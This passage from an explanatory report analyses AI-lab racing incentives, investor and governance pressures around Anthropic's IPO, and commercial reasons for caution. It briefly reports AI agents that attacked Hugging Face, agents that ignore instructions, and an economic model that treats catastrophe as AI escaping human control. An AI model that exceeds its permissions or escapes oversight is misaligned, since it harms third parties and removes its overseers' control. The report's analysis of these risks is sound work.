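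Labs keep racing because they compete for a prize and because each ignores the harm its speed does to the other labs, which is an externality. Each of these forces strengthens the other. Without the prize, labs would devote 0.33% of their computing power to stronger models. If they still competed for the prize but each took full account of the danger its own research created, they would devote 3.1%. With both forces present, the share is 50%.

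More labs make the race faster. The hurdle is 5.0% a month with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four, and four labs would put as much computing power into stronger AI as the model allows. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result in a model where companies split a fixed pool of resources. With more companies, more of the pool goes to speed and less to safety. Once the market passes a critical size, companies race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Mergers could therefore make the race safer, though a merged company might also charge customers more.

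Gan also finds that open source could slow the race if every lab published its discoveries immediately. No lab could get ahead, so working faster would no longer help it win the prize. Each lab's work would also advance all the labs at once, so each would weigh the full danger against its own small gain from finishing sooner. In theory, they would all slow to the pace set by the common rule.

Real open-source releases come late, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever the labs publish. The model also treats catastrophe as AI escaping human control, which leaves out one of Amodei's main concerns, that criminals or terrorists would use what the labs published. Research in the model takes time and carries risk but requires no money, so the result does not show that investors would still pay for discoveries that every rival gets free.

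### How far to trust the numbers

Gan calls the inputs illustrative. The 18 months, the 75% and the three labs are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. Gan assumed that racing labs would use half of their computing power on stronger models, then chose κ to match. The finding that the prize accounts for most of the racing hurdle therefore depends on these assumptions, not on measurements of the AI market.

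The assumed 50% is probably too low for Anthropic, which in early 2026 spent about four times as much on computing for research as for customers. Raising it to 75% increases the estimated chance of catastrophe in a race only slightly, from 75% to 79%.

The assumed level of danger matters much more. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, about seven times what the labs would accept together, and a common rule would reduce the risk to 3.8%. Below about 11.8%, no value of κ fits the assumption that labs devote 50% of their computing power to stronger models, because impatience and the externality alone would make them devote more. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%. The surveys do not cover a takeoff at full speed, which is presumably more dangerous, but many experts would put the risk near or below 11.8%.

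The calibration also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. If the same danger is spread over fewer months, each month is more dangerous, so getting through the period faster has a safety benefit. If κ stays at 0.075, labs facing a 9- or 12-month takeoff race as fast as the model allows.

Labs in the model also earn nothing from customers during the race. Real labs give up sales when they use scarce chips for training, which is a reason to slow down, but they also need better AI systems to attract customers. The model doesn't show which effect is larger. Its most useful result is the gap between what a lab would accept alone and what all the labs would accept together. That gap exists whenever arriving early helps a lab win business from its rivals or a lab's speed endangers them.

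### When companies hold back without a rule

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one pace for the whole race, but real companies can slow down, watch what a rival does and speed up again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can do this and finds that they sometimes hold back without a government or contract forcing them to.

Each company chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed speed, g, which is also between 0 and 1. A catastrophe can happen only while the more advanced company is ahead of that knowledge, and it permanently ends both companies' profits. A company's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's improves. The companies can race at full speed or "pace", which means advancing only as fast as safety allows.

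Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and g is ½. If both companies race, they advance faster than safety by ½, so their profits grow faster by ½ × (2 − 1) = 0.5. If the hazard of racing is below 0.5, lasting restraint is not an equilibrium, because either company would gain by racing. A company that paces while its rival races gives up ½ × 2 = 1 in growth. If the hazard is above 1, pacing for a time is worth that loss, so it is no longer an equilibrium for both companies to always race at full speed.

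At a hazard between 0.5 and 1, the companies may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other. At a hazard of 0.9, pacing together is worth about 16% more to each company than racing together. But if a company with a small lead slows down against a rival that is determined to race, then speeds up again once the rival has caught up, it earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. Both companies might therefore race even though each wishes that neither did.

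Public statements could matter in this middle range. Soon after Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support. If each man's statement made the others expect restraint, their companies might find it easier to hold back, although a company that intended to race could say the same thing.

A company that puts more weight on distant profits is also more willing to slow down, because it has more to lose from a catastrophe. A lab that needs sales to grow quickly to pay its computing bills would be less willing. If AI is already far ahead of safety, both companies keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and leave them exposed to danger throughout.

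In this model, only a catastrophe that ends the companies' own profits can restrain them. The damage that Amodei fears from AI agents, for example, would fall mostly on other people, and the lab responsible might survive it. So the companies could have little reason to slow down even if the danger to the public were very high. Both companies in the model also know exactly how dangerous racing is. Real executives disagree about this, and one who thought the danger was small would race even if everyone else wanted to pace.

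### When nobody can see whether a rival has slowed down

A lab may use a new model internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh examine what happens when rivals can see only released models. If safety advances at half of full speed and a model stays hidden for six months, a company that secretly breaks an understanding to pace can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival finds out. In the middle range of danger, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough. If the danger is high enough that a company would pace even if its rival raced, pacing can last however long the delay is. They suggest placing outside evaluators inside the labs, such as staff from METR, which tests AI models.

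*Racing to Ruin*, which the same economists finished two months earlier, treats stopping as permanent. In its model, danger comes only from developing AI further, so a company that stops can keep earning money from what it has already built. If the companies see each other's decisions at once, then in every equilibrium they stop no later than the point at which a company would stop if it believed its rival would go no further. A company that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too, because the rival no longer has a competitor to stay ahead of.

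The reasoning can fail when companies are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A company that stops loses ground until its rival finds out, and the rival's research still endangers both. If the average delay is too long, there is an equilibrium in which both companies race forever and a catastrophe is certain. In one worked example, this happens when the average delay exceeds 15 units of time, or 15 years if the example's discount rate of 0.1 means 10% a year. Delays between real labs are far shorter, but the example also assumes a very high risk, a 63% chance of catastrophe in each year of racing.

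Even with faster news, each company is still tempted to let the other stop first. Fudenberg and Koh compare this to a war of attrition, in which each side hopes to outlast the other. Faster news reduces what a company gains by holding out, so there is less extra development.

Trust also matters, because a company may fear that its rival will never stop. If the companies have little trust in each other, both race until there is a catastrophe. With more trust, they may either stop together at once or race forever. Once trust is high enough, two companies that would each stop if the other did are very unlikely to race forever.

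Better monitoring can make things worse, because a company that expects to learn quickly whether its rival has stopped may wait for proof instead of stopping at the agreed time. In the same example, suppose each company believes there is only an 8% chance that the other would ever stop. If news that a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average, they can still stop together. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, waiting for proof becomes too tempting and they race to catastrophe. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Partial monitoring could therefore be worse than none, although only at some levels of trust.

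This partly explains why Armstrong and colleagues find information harmful while the later papers mostly find it helpful. A lab has a reason to cut corners if it learns that a rival is close behind, but a reason to stop if it learns that the rival has stopped. Monitors might prevent some of the corner-cutting if they could confirm a slowdown without revealing how advanced each lab was.

### How people and language models play the race

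There is little direct evidence of how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online and had each play a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in every round, 2.4 instead of 1 if the other player chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the other chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them.

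Each Unsafe choice raised a player's risk of a setback. Choosing Unsafe every time raised it to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Only players who won or tied faced this risk, and a setback wiped out everything they had earned.

The rules give each player a strong temptation to choose Unsafe. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, players in the 90% group each earn 59 points if both always choose Safe, and can each expect fewer than 7 if both always choose Unsafe. But if one player chooses Unsafe just once and the other never does, the first can expect about 99 points and the second gets fewer than 9.

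The researchers had registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and the results supported neither. People chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. A separate test of how willing people were to gamble did not predict their choices in the race. The researchers added the 10% group later.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by 80–90%. People who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

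The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players in a pair had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left out players' first choices. The pattern also seemed to disappear among players who had just chosen Unsafe. All these findings are exploratory, so a new experiment would need to confirm them.

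Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition made people less careful than they would have been alone. Each player's haste also endangered only that player, whereas in the models of AI competition one company's haste endangers everyone. The experiment gives modest support to the idea that people hurry when their rivals do. It is weaker evidence of how a company's board would act, since a board has months to deliberate and far more at stake.

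In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI language models play the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Each model mostly kept to a few patterns of play, while people used all 11 patterns the researchers identified.

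A model can choose a legal move without following the game. The researchers tested this in detail on Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. They also set the game in different stories and replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. The story affected the model's choices only when P meant Safe, although the game was the same either way. These results are exploratory too. The outcome of a simulated race depends heavily on which model plays and how the researchers word the game, so it is poor evidence of what an AI company would do.

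## How do investors, valuations and ownership rules press on the decision?

Managers who worry about rivals also have to think about their owners. Investors have bought shares in the leading labs at prices that make sense only if sales keep growing quickly, and many employees hold shares too. In November 2026, two months after Amodei called for slower progress, Anthropic held its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Its filing describes in unusual detail who can overrule whom at a frontier lab.

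### Growth that investors have already paid for

Anthropic's shares went on sale at $83 each. That valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The new valuation was more than 18 times the annual sales implied by the company's October run rate.

Suppose investors want to earn 10% a year, and that in five years a more mature Anthropic is worth eight times its annual sales (both numbers are invented). The company would then have to be worth about $2.4 trillion, so its annual sales would have to reach about $300 billion, nearly four times their current rate. If sales only doubled, the company would be worth $1.3 trillion and the investors would have lost money despite that growth.

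According to early figures in October, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 45% higher than the previous quarter's. Mowshowitz wrote that this "was not good growth" and estimated from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, that the news lowered the company's value by about 4%.

Managers help set these expectations. Anthropic has told investors of a potential market worth $30 trillion, as Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* This is an estimate of what all possible customers might spend, not a sales forecast, and it equals roughly a quarter of the world's annual economic output. A company that describes its prospects this way will find it harder to explain a later choice to grow slowly.

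### How a low share price causes trouble

A company receives money when it first sells its shares. Later trades only move money between investors, so a falling share price does not take cash from the company. Managers care about the price mainly because they expect to use shares again.

A higher share price lets a company raise money by issuing fewer new shares. If Anthropic wanted another $80 billion at its flotation price, it would have to issue new shares equal to about 5% of the existing ones. At half that price it would have to issue about 11%, which would leave the current owners with a smaller share of the company. Even without a vote, investors can press a lab to grow by offering less for its shares. A lab that will not promise growth must then accept worse terms or do without the money.

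Private investors can also attach conditions. In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure itself by the end of the year. OpenAI finished restructuring that October.

Anthropic can turn down such terms for now. Its cash far exceeds its bills for the coming year, and its operating loss for the first nine months of 2026 was only $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion (cited in Lévesque, 2026, *Public Good or Private Gain?*). OpenAI is using up cash quickly, so it is less able to refuse them.

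Labs also pay their staff partly in shares. If an engineer owns $4 million of shares and the price halves, a rival can offer to make up the missing $2 million. The lab must then hand out more shares or risk losing the engineer, and every departure may also help a rival catch up. Karpf says competitors do offer Anthropic's top engineers eight- or nine-figure pay.

However, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes tension among Anthropic's employees between those hoping to gain from the flotation and effective altruists, who belong to a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long worried about AI. Some employees might leave if a slowdown reduced the value of their shares, while others might leave if Anthropic did not slow down and they thought it was breaking its promises.

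OpenAI's experience shows how much power staff can have. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts how the board fired Altman on 17 November 2023 and took him back four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the crisis put at risk a planned deal to let them sell some of their shares. An independent review later found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns. So shareholders did not overrule a safety decision, but the board was unable to enforce its dismissal of the chief executive despite having a clear legal right to dismiss him.

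AI labs can also use their shares to buy other companies. In 2025 OpenAI used its shares to buy io, a hardware start-up co-founded by the designer Jony Ive, in a deal worth about $6.5 billion. A lab worth $1.5 trillion can buy a $15 billion start-up by issuing shares worth 1% of the company, but if its share price halves, it needs to issue 2%. Start-up owners will then ask for more shares, or for cash, and a lab that refuses will lose some deals, perhaps to a rival. This is probably the weakest of the pressures, because a lab can train better models without buying other companies.

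Shareholders can also vote directors out or sue them. How well either works depends on the law and on who holds the votes.

### What the law asks of directors

American law gives company directors more freedom to forgo profit than people often claim. Most large US companies follow Delaware law, which requires directors to act carefully and loyally for the company and its shareholders. Courts there rarely overturn a business decision if the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest. The directors of an ordinary company could therefore justify delaying a dangerous model by explaining that an accident would drive away customers and lead to lawsuits.

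Their legal position would be weaker if they admitted that they wanted the delay for the good of humanity even though it would cost shareholders money. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence that the controlling shareholders of the classified-advertising website Craigslist had adopted to protect its public-spirited culture. The court said that people who choose a for-profit company must accept the duties that come with it.

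Directors' duty to shareholders is strictest when they sell the whole company for cash. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. He says the price was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong owner for a public forum.

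Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form meant to avoid that situation. Anthropic says in its filing that it must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors could openly give up some profit for safety. Delaware law protects that choice if the directors are well informed, have no conflict of interest, and decide as a person of sound judgment could.

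The law permits such a choice but does very little to require it. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and in a listed company they must own at least $2 million of shares, or 2% of the total if that is less. Someone harmed by an AI system could not sue under this rule on the grounds that the directors put too much weight on profit.

A company also has wide freedom to decide what counts as a public benefit. In its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic assesses itself against five aims, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and making safety a universal practice supported by law. The trust that chooses some of its directors adds a commentary. Other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller, so courts have had little chance to decide how the balance works when hundreds of billions of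 dollars are at stake.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company, fills three of them directly. Shareholders fill another three, and the founders hold most of the votes through a special share. The trust nominates the seventh director, but Ortutay reports that the board's nominating committee must agree to that director's appointment or removal, and that the founders will probably control the committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Amodei's sister Daniela, a co-founder and Anthropic's president, sits on it. Stock-exchange rules usually require independent directors on nominating committees but exempt companies with a controlling owner.

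The trust's majority on the board is less secure than it looks. Gadinis says that if the trustees wanted a slowdown and the managers didn't, the trustees could not order one. They would have to replace directors, and might not be able to replace a majority. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. He considers the trust a sound governance body, but not one built around AI safety. Its four current members include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

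Outside shareholders have much less power. Anthropic tells them in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting shares.

The flotation took away some of the investors' formal power. Earlier investors could choose one director, as the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) explains in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, and under an older version of the company's charter that director could help approve or block certain decisions. The founders' votes now decide every board seat that the trust does not fill.

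Unless a majority of the seven founders agree on how to vote their special share, its votes divide in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes. A split over safety could therefore let outside investors decide who fills three board seats, though they could not vote directly on whether to train a model. The special share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. After that, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which will slow any attempt to replace them.

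Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the flotation price. Each has promised to give away 80% of that, which would leave about $4 billion. The promise makes personal greed a less likely motive, but the founders still have a reason to want a high share price, since they could do more for good causes with $16 billion than with $8 billion.

It remains unclear who would decide whether to hold back a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the filing that refers such a decision to the board. In practice, managers may make it unless the directors step in.

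### What Anthropic tells investors about safety and profit

Anthropic devotes about 94 of the roughly 300 pages of its IPO filing to risks. One is that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Another is that no insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the damage from an AI catastrophe. The risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

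Long warnings are partly a legal defence. Investors can sue a listed company that misleads them, but they will find it hard to claim they were misled about a danger the company described at length. A warning that the company might put its mission before profit offers the same defence.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wants to look like a normal business. As he reads it, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but will slow its research only if the whole industry does. It also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. Shareholders who read the filing closely would have little reason to expect Anthropic to slow down alone.

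Anthropic has already taken one large commercial risk on principle by refusing to let the US government use its models for any lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon later labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warns in the filing that the dispute could drive away other customers too. Yet by November investors valued it at 55% more than they had in May. This supports the view that its managers can defy a powerful customer without a shareholder revolt. But the refusal did not require Anthropic to give up its overall growth, as a long slowdown might.

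### OpenAI and the labs inside larger companies

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, controls OpenAI. It owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove every director. An agreement with California's attorney general also lets the foundation's safety committee halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's trust has no comparable published power over a particular release.

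To use that power, the committee would still have to confront the managers. Stokel-Walker explains that the chief executive, or someone the company designates, normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee would have to step in afterwards. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a charity law specialist, told him that for such people "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, which reduces the conflict. But the foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's value, whereas the trust's share in Anthropic pays nothing.

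OpenAI has not yet listed its shares. 정 (2026) reports in *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향* that Altman said on 12 September 2026, the day Amodei published his essay, that going public that year would be unwise. This is weak evidence that he wanted to protect safety decisions from shareholders, because interest rates were rising and investors were nervous, which are ordinary reasons to wait. Waiting also keeps OpenAI dependent on private investors, who, unlike buyers of a few listed shares, can bargain over its structure.

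The prospect of going public could weaken OpenAI's safeguards before any shares are sold. One critic told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable price, the company might ask the attorneys general to change their agreement with it. Investors could therefore press for weaker safeguards through the price they were willing to pay, without suing or removing a director.

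Google DeepMind has no outside shareholders of its own. Its parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit company and can fund it from advertising and other businesses. Meta's lab is in a similar position. The table shows the main differences.

| Lab | Who chooses the directors | Main sources of new money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Trust fills three seats and nominates a fourth; founders' votes decide the other three | Customers, share sales |
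| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Customers, private investors |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders elect Alphabet's board; its two founders have long held most of the votes | Alphabet's profits and borrowing |
| Meta | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | Profits and borrowing, possibly new shares |

A lab inside a profitable company can survive a bad year more easily than an independent one. A three-month delay at Google DeepMind would hardly affect Alphabet's ability to pay its bills. But Hassabis would have to persuade Alphabet's executives to accept the delay, and they want better AI for the company's search, advertising and cloud businesses. Meta may also need outside money. In October 2026 it was considering a record $95 billion share sale to fund its AI expansion, according to a KSL headline. If the sale went ahead, Zuckerberg would still control the shareholder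 vote, but he would need investors to buy the new shares.

### How well do these structures protect managers?

Lévesque, a law professor, compares Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that they all "ultimately move to the beat of the market", whatever their legal form. All three have kept expanding, which fits that description but does not show that investors are the cause. Fear of rivals or the founders' sincere desire to build powerful AI would produce the same behaviour.

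Anthropic's outside shareholders cannot outvote its founders, and the law gives its directors more freedom than those of an ordinary company. Yet it invests as heavily as companies with more ordinary ownership, so neither shareholders' votes nor the law keeps it from slowing down. The remaining explanations are its need for money, its employees' wishes, competition and its founders' own plans.

The need for money would matter mainly in a long slowdown. If several years of weak growth left Anthropic short of cash for its computing contracts, it would have to raise more from investors when they had reason to offer less. Chuck Carlson of Horizon Investment Services told Reuters in September that shareholders in the listed labs "are going to be demanding of them to continue to grow".

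Employees could react much sooner than lenders or investors, because they can leave within weeks, but there is little evidence of how they would respond to a slowdown. The revolt at OpenAI was over Sam Altman's firing, and staff at a lab that slowed for a reason they believed in might accept a fall in the value of their shares. Their choice would also depend on whether rival labs were still hiring. If a rule slowed every lab, employees would have less reason to move.

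Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it comes second to his commercial ambitions: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." That is a fair description of his priorities, since Anthropic had plenty of cash and could have waited. But if a lab's managers want to remain free to slow down later, selling shares to people with almost no say is one of the safer ways to raise money.

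### What the record share sale can show

Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70–78 each, according to Telecompaper's *Anthropic prices 980 million IPO shares at USD 83*, which would have raised at most $64 billion. The offering grew to 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81 billion, the largest IPO ever. Existing shareholders sold about 24 million of those shares and Anthropic sold the rest (Anthropic, 2026), so about $79 billion went to the company before fees.

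Buyers knew that Anthropic's chief executive wanted the industry to slow down, that AI might be catastrophically dangerous and that they would have no real vote. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that the company's status as a public benefit corporation might lead some investors to pay less. Even if some did, demand was strong enough to push the price above the planned range.

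Investors often accept weak voting rights in technology companies. Lichtenberg cites data on American technology IPOs since 1980 from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. Companies with more than one class of share beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that founder control makes companies more valuable, because founders of very promising companies can insist on keeping control, and those companies might have done well anyway.

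The sale proves less about a slowdown, because nobody knows what price Anthropic would have fetched if Amodei had never called for one. Buyers may have thought a slowdown would not happen or would be short. They may also have expected a rule common to all labs, which makes every lab more valuable in Gan's model of the race. The shares on sale were only about 5% of the company, so the offering needed buyers only among the investors most optimistic about AI.

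Anthropic's flotation shows that a company can raise money after its chief executive has publicly asked for slower progress. It raised more than any company before it. But Anthropic was growing quickly and, on Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, had not promised to slow down unless its rivals did. Investors have not yet had to decide how much they would pay for a lab that holds back a profitable model while its competitors carry on.

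## Are there commercial reasons to be careful?

An AI company whose models cause harm can lose customers, face lawsuits and pay fines, so the profit motive also gives it some reason to be careful. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, attributes this incentive to customers' demand for safety and companies' fear of costly regulation, but warns that fierce competition may distort it. How careful the incentive makes a company depends on who is harmed when a model fails and who pays for the damage.

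### Do customers pay for models they can trust?

Anthropic's founders wanted to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. They hoped for what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. In such a race, customers prefer a model they can trust, so the careful company wins business, and its rivals copy its precautions to win the customers back.

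There is some evidence that customers care about safety. The investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 600 American IT managers for *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2024). When they changed models, 46% gave security and safety as a reason, 44% gave price and 42% gave performance. Those figures are too close to rank, and Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. "Security" also includes keeping a company's data private, which has little to do with preventing catastrophes.

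There is also evidence that companies copy each other's precautions. In 2023 many businesses feared copyright lawsuits over text and images that AI had produced for them. Microsoft promised that September to defend its customers and pay any damages. Google followed in October, OpenAI in November and Anthropic in December. Anthropic also published a safety policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar policies by May 2024. Governments were pressing for such policies at the time, so customers may have had little to do with it. Companies can also follow each other in relaxing precautions. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

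The copyright promises protect customers from a harm they would otherwise bear. A business will pay for a model that doesn't leak its data, delete its files or insult its clients. It has much less reason to pay for a model that refuses to help a stranger build a biological weapon. Protecting customers and protecting the public overlap, since an agent that ignores instructions endangers both. But some customers want fewer limits. The Pentagon, for example, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused.

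Amodei no longer relies on competition alone. Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators fits the idea of a race to the top, but he wants the companies to coordinate on limiting the speed of progress.

### A model of who pays for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI company, the provider, that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it pays a penalty, but the provider loses nothing directly. Real contracts are similar, in that the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic have generally capped a customer's claims at about what it paid in the previous year.

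The provider first decides how much safety training to give its model, then bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency can add safety training of its own before they all compete for travellers. An agency's cost per sale is:

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

- n is the provider's safety training, which helps every agency.
- k is the agency's own safety training, which helps only that agency.
- ρ (rho), between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general training carries over to the agency's work.
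- b is the cost of accidents that training can reduce.
- β (beta) measures how quickly training reduces them.
- a is the cost that would remain even with a perfectly trained model.

Suppose β is 1, so that doubling the training halves the preventable losses. Suppose also, with invented dollar figures, that an agency loses $16 million ÷ N to accidents, where N is the total units of training from the provider and the agency, and that each unit the agency adds costs it $1 million. If the provider has supplied none, the agency will want four units, which leave it with $4 million of losses and a $4 million training bill. Three or five units would cost more in total. If the provider has already supplied one unit, the agency adds three, and if the provider has supplied six, it adds none.

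Competition makes the agencies more careful than would maximize their combined profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from the others. Suppose there are five agencies whose services are close substitutes (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical). Each agency's profit is then about 3.7 times as sensitive to its own costs as the group's combined profit is. If the five acted together, they would each choose about two units of training instead of four. But competition also reduces profits, and an agency with more rivals spends less on safety because it has fewer sales to protect.

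The provider gains from safety only through its fees. Suppose it could spend $6 million on training that would save each of the five agencies $2 million. If it received half of the $10 million saved, it would collect only $5 million, so it would not do the training, even though the provider and the agencies together would be $4 million better off if it did.

Charging by use makes this worse because it raises an agency's cost on every sale. The agency therefore loses more than a dollar of profit for each dollar the provider collects. In the example, the provider would collect only about $3.5 million. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses that pay by use.

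The chatbots in this example end up just as safe, because the agencies do the training themselves at greater expense. The provider raises overall safety only if it does more than the agencies would have done. It is most likely to do this when it has many customers, since the same training helps them all.

Regulation works in a similar way. If a law made the provider supply three units, the agencies would cut their own training from four units to one and the total would stay at four. A minimum of six would raise the total to six. Tsoy finds that minimum standards never reduce overall safety if the regulator enforces them perfectly, but strict ones cut profits and could drive the provider out of the market. In an earlier model with only one customer, by Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, weak rules can reduce safety.

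Moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider only raises the fee to cover it. New liability increases safety training if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the extra cost mainly shrinks the business and may leave less reason to invest in safety.

In Tsoy's model, adding providers lowers fees but doesn't change safety spending, whereas in the race models more labs mean less safety. The results differ because safety training in Tsoy's model costs money but takes no time and never makes the AI less useful, so a careful provider doesn't fall behind. The model also leaves out catastrophes and suits everyday failures, where the business using the AI pays for much of the harm and can bargain with the company that made it.

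### Lawsuits, fines and insurance

Courts and regulators can make a lab pay for harm to people who are not its customers. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that its agents' attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). It is too early to say what the case might cost.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine the makers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The cap is based on the previous year's turnover, which helps companies that are growing quickly. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, according to Mills' *Scoop: OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). Its maximum fine in 2026 was therefore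 about $138 million, less than its average daily revenue in the third quarter. Its maximum fine in 2027 will be at least $1 billion.

The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the European Union, which could cost a lab far more than a fine. The driverless-taxi company Cruise shows how much permission to operate can matter. One of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, and California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because officials believed the company had withheld footage. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

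Insurance can reward caution in advance, because an insurer may inspect a company's safeguards and charge more if they are weak. But in November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. A company without insurance must pay for its own accidents, which gives it a reason to be careful, but no insurer checks its safeguards.

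Legal claims are most dangerous to small companies. Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, declared bankruptcy in October 2026 after facing lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In December a buyer bid just over $32 million for its platform, about 3% of the company's earlier billion-dollar valuation. It is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed, since Google had also hired away the company's founders in 2024. But the families had chat records linking a particular product to a particular child, which is stronger evidence than most people harmed by AI would have.

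### Did the Hugging Face attack hurt OpenAI's business?

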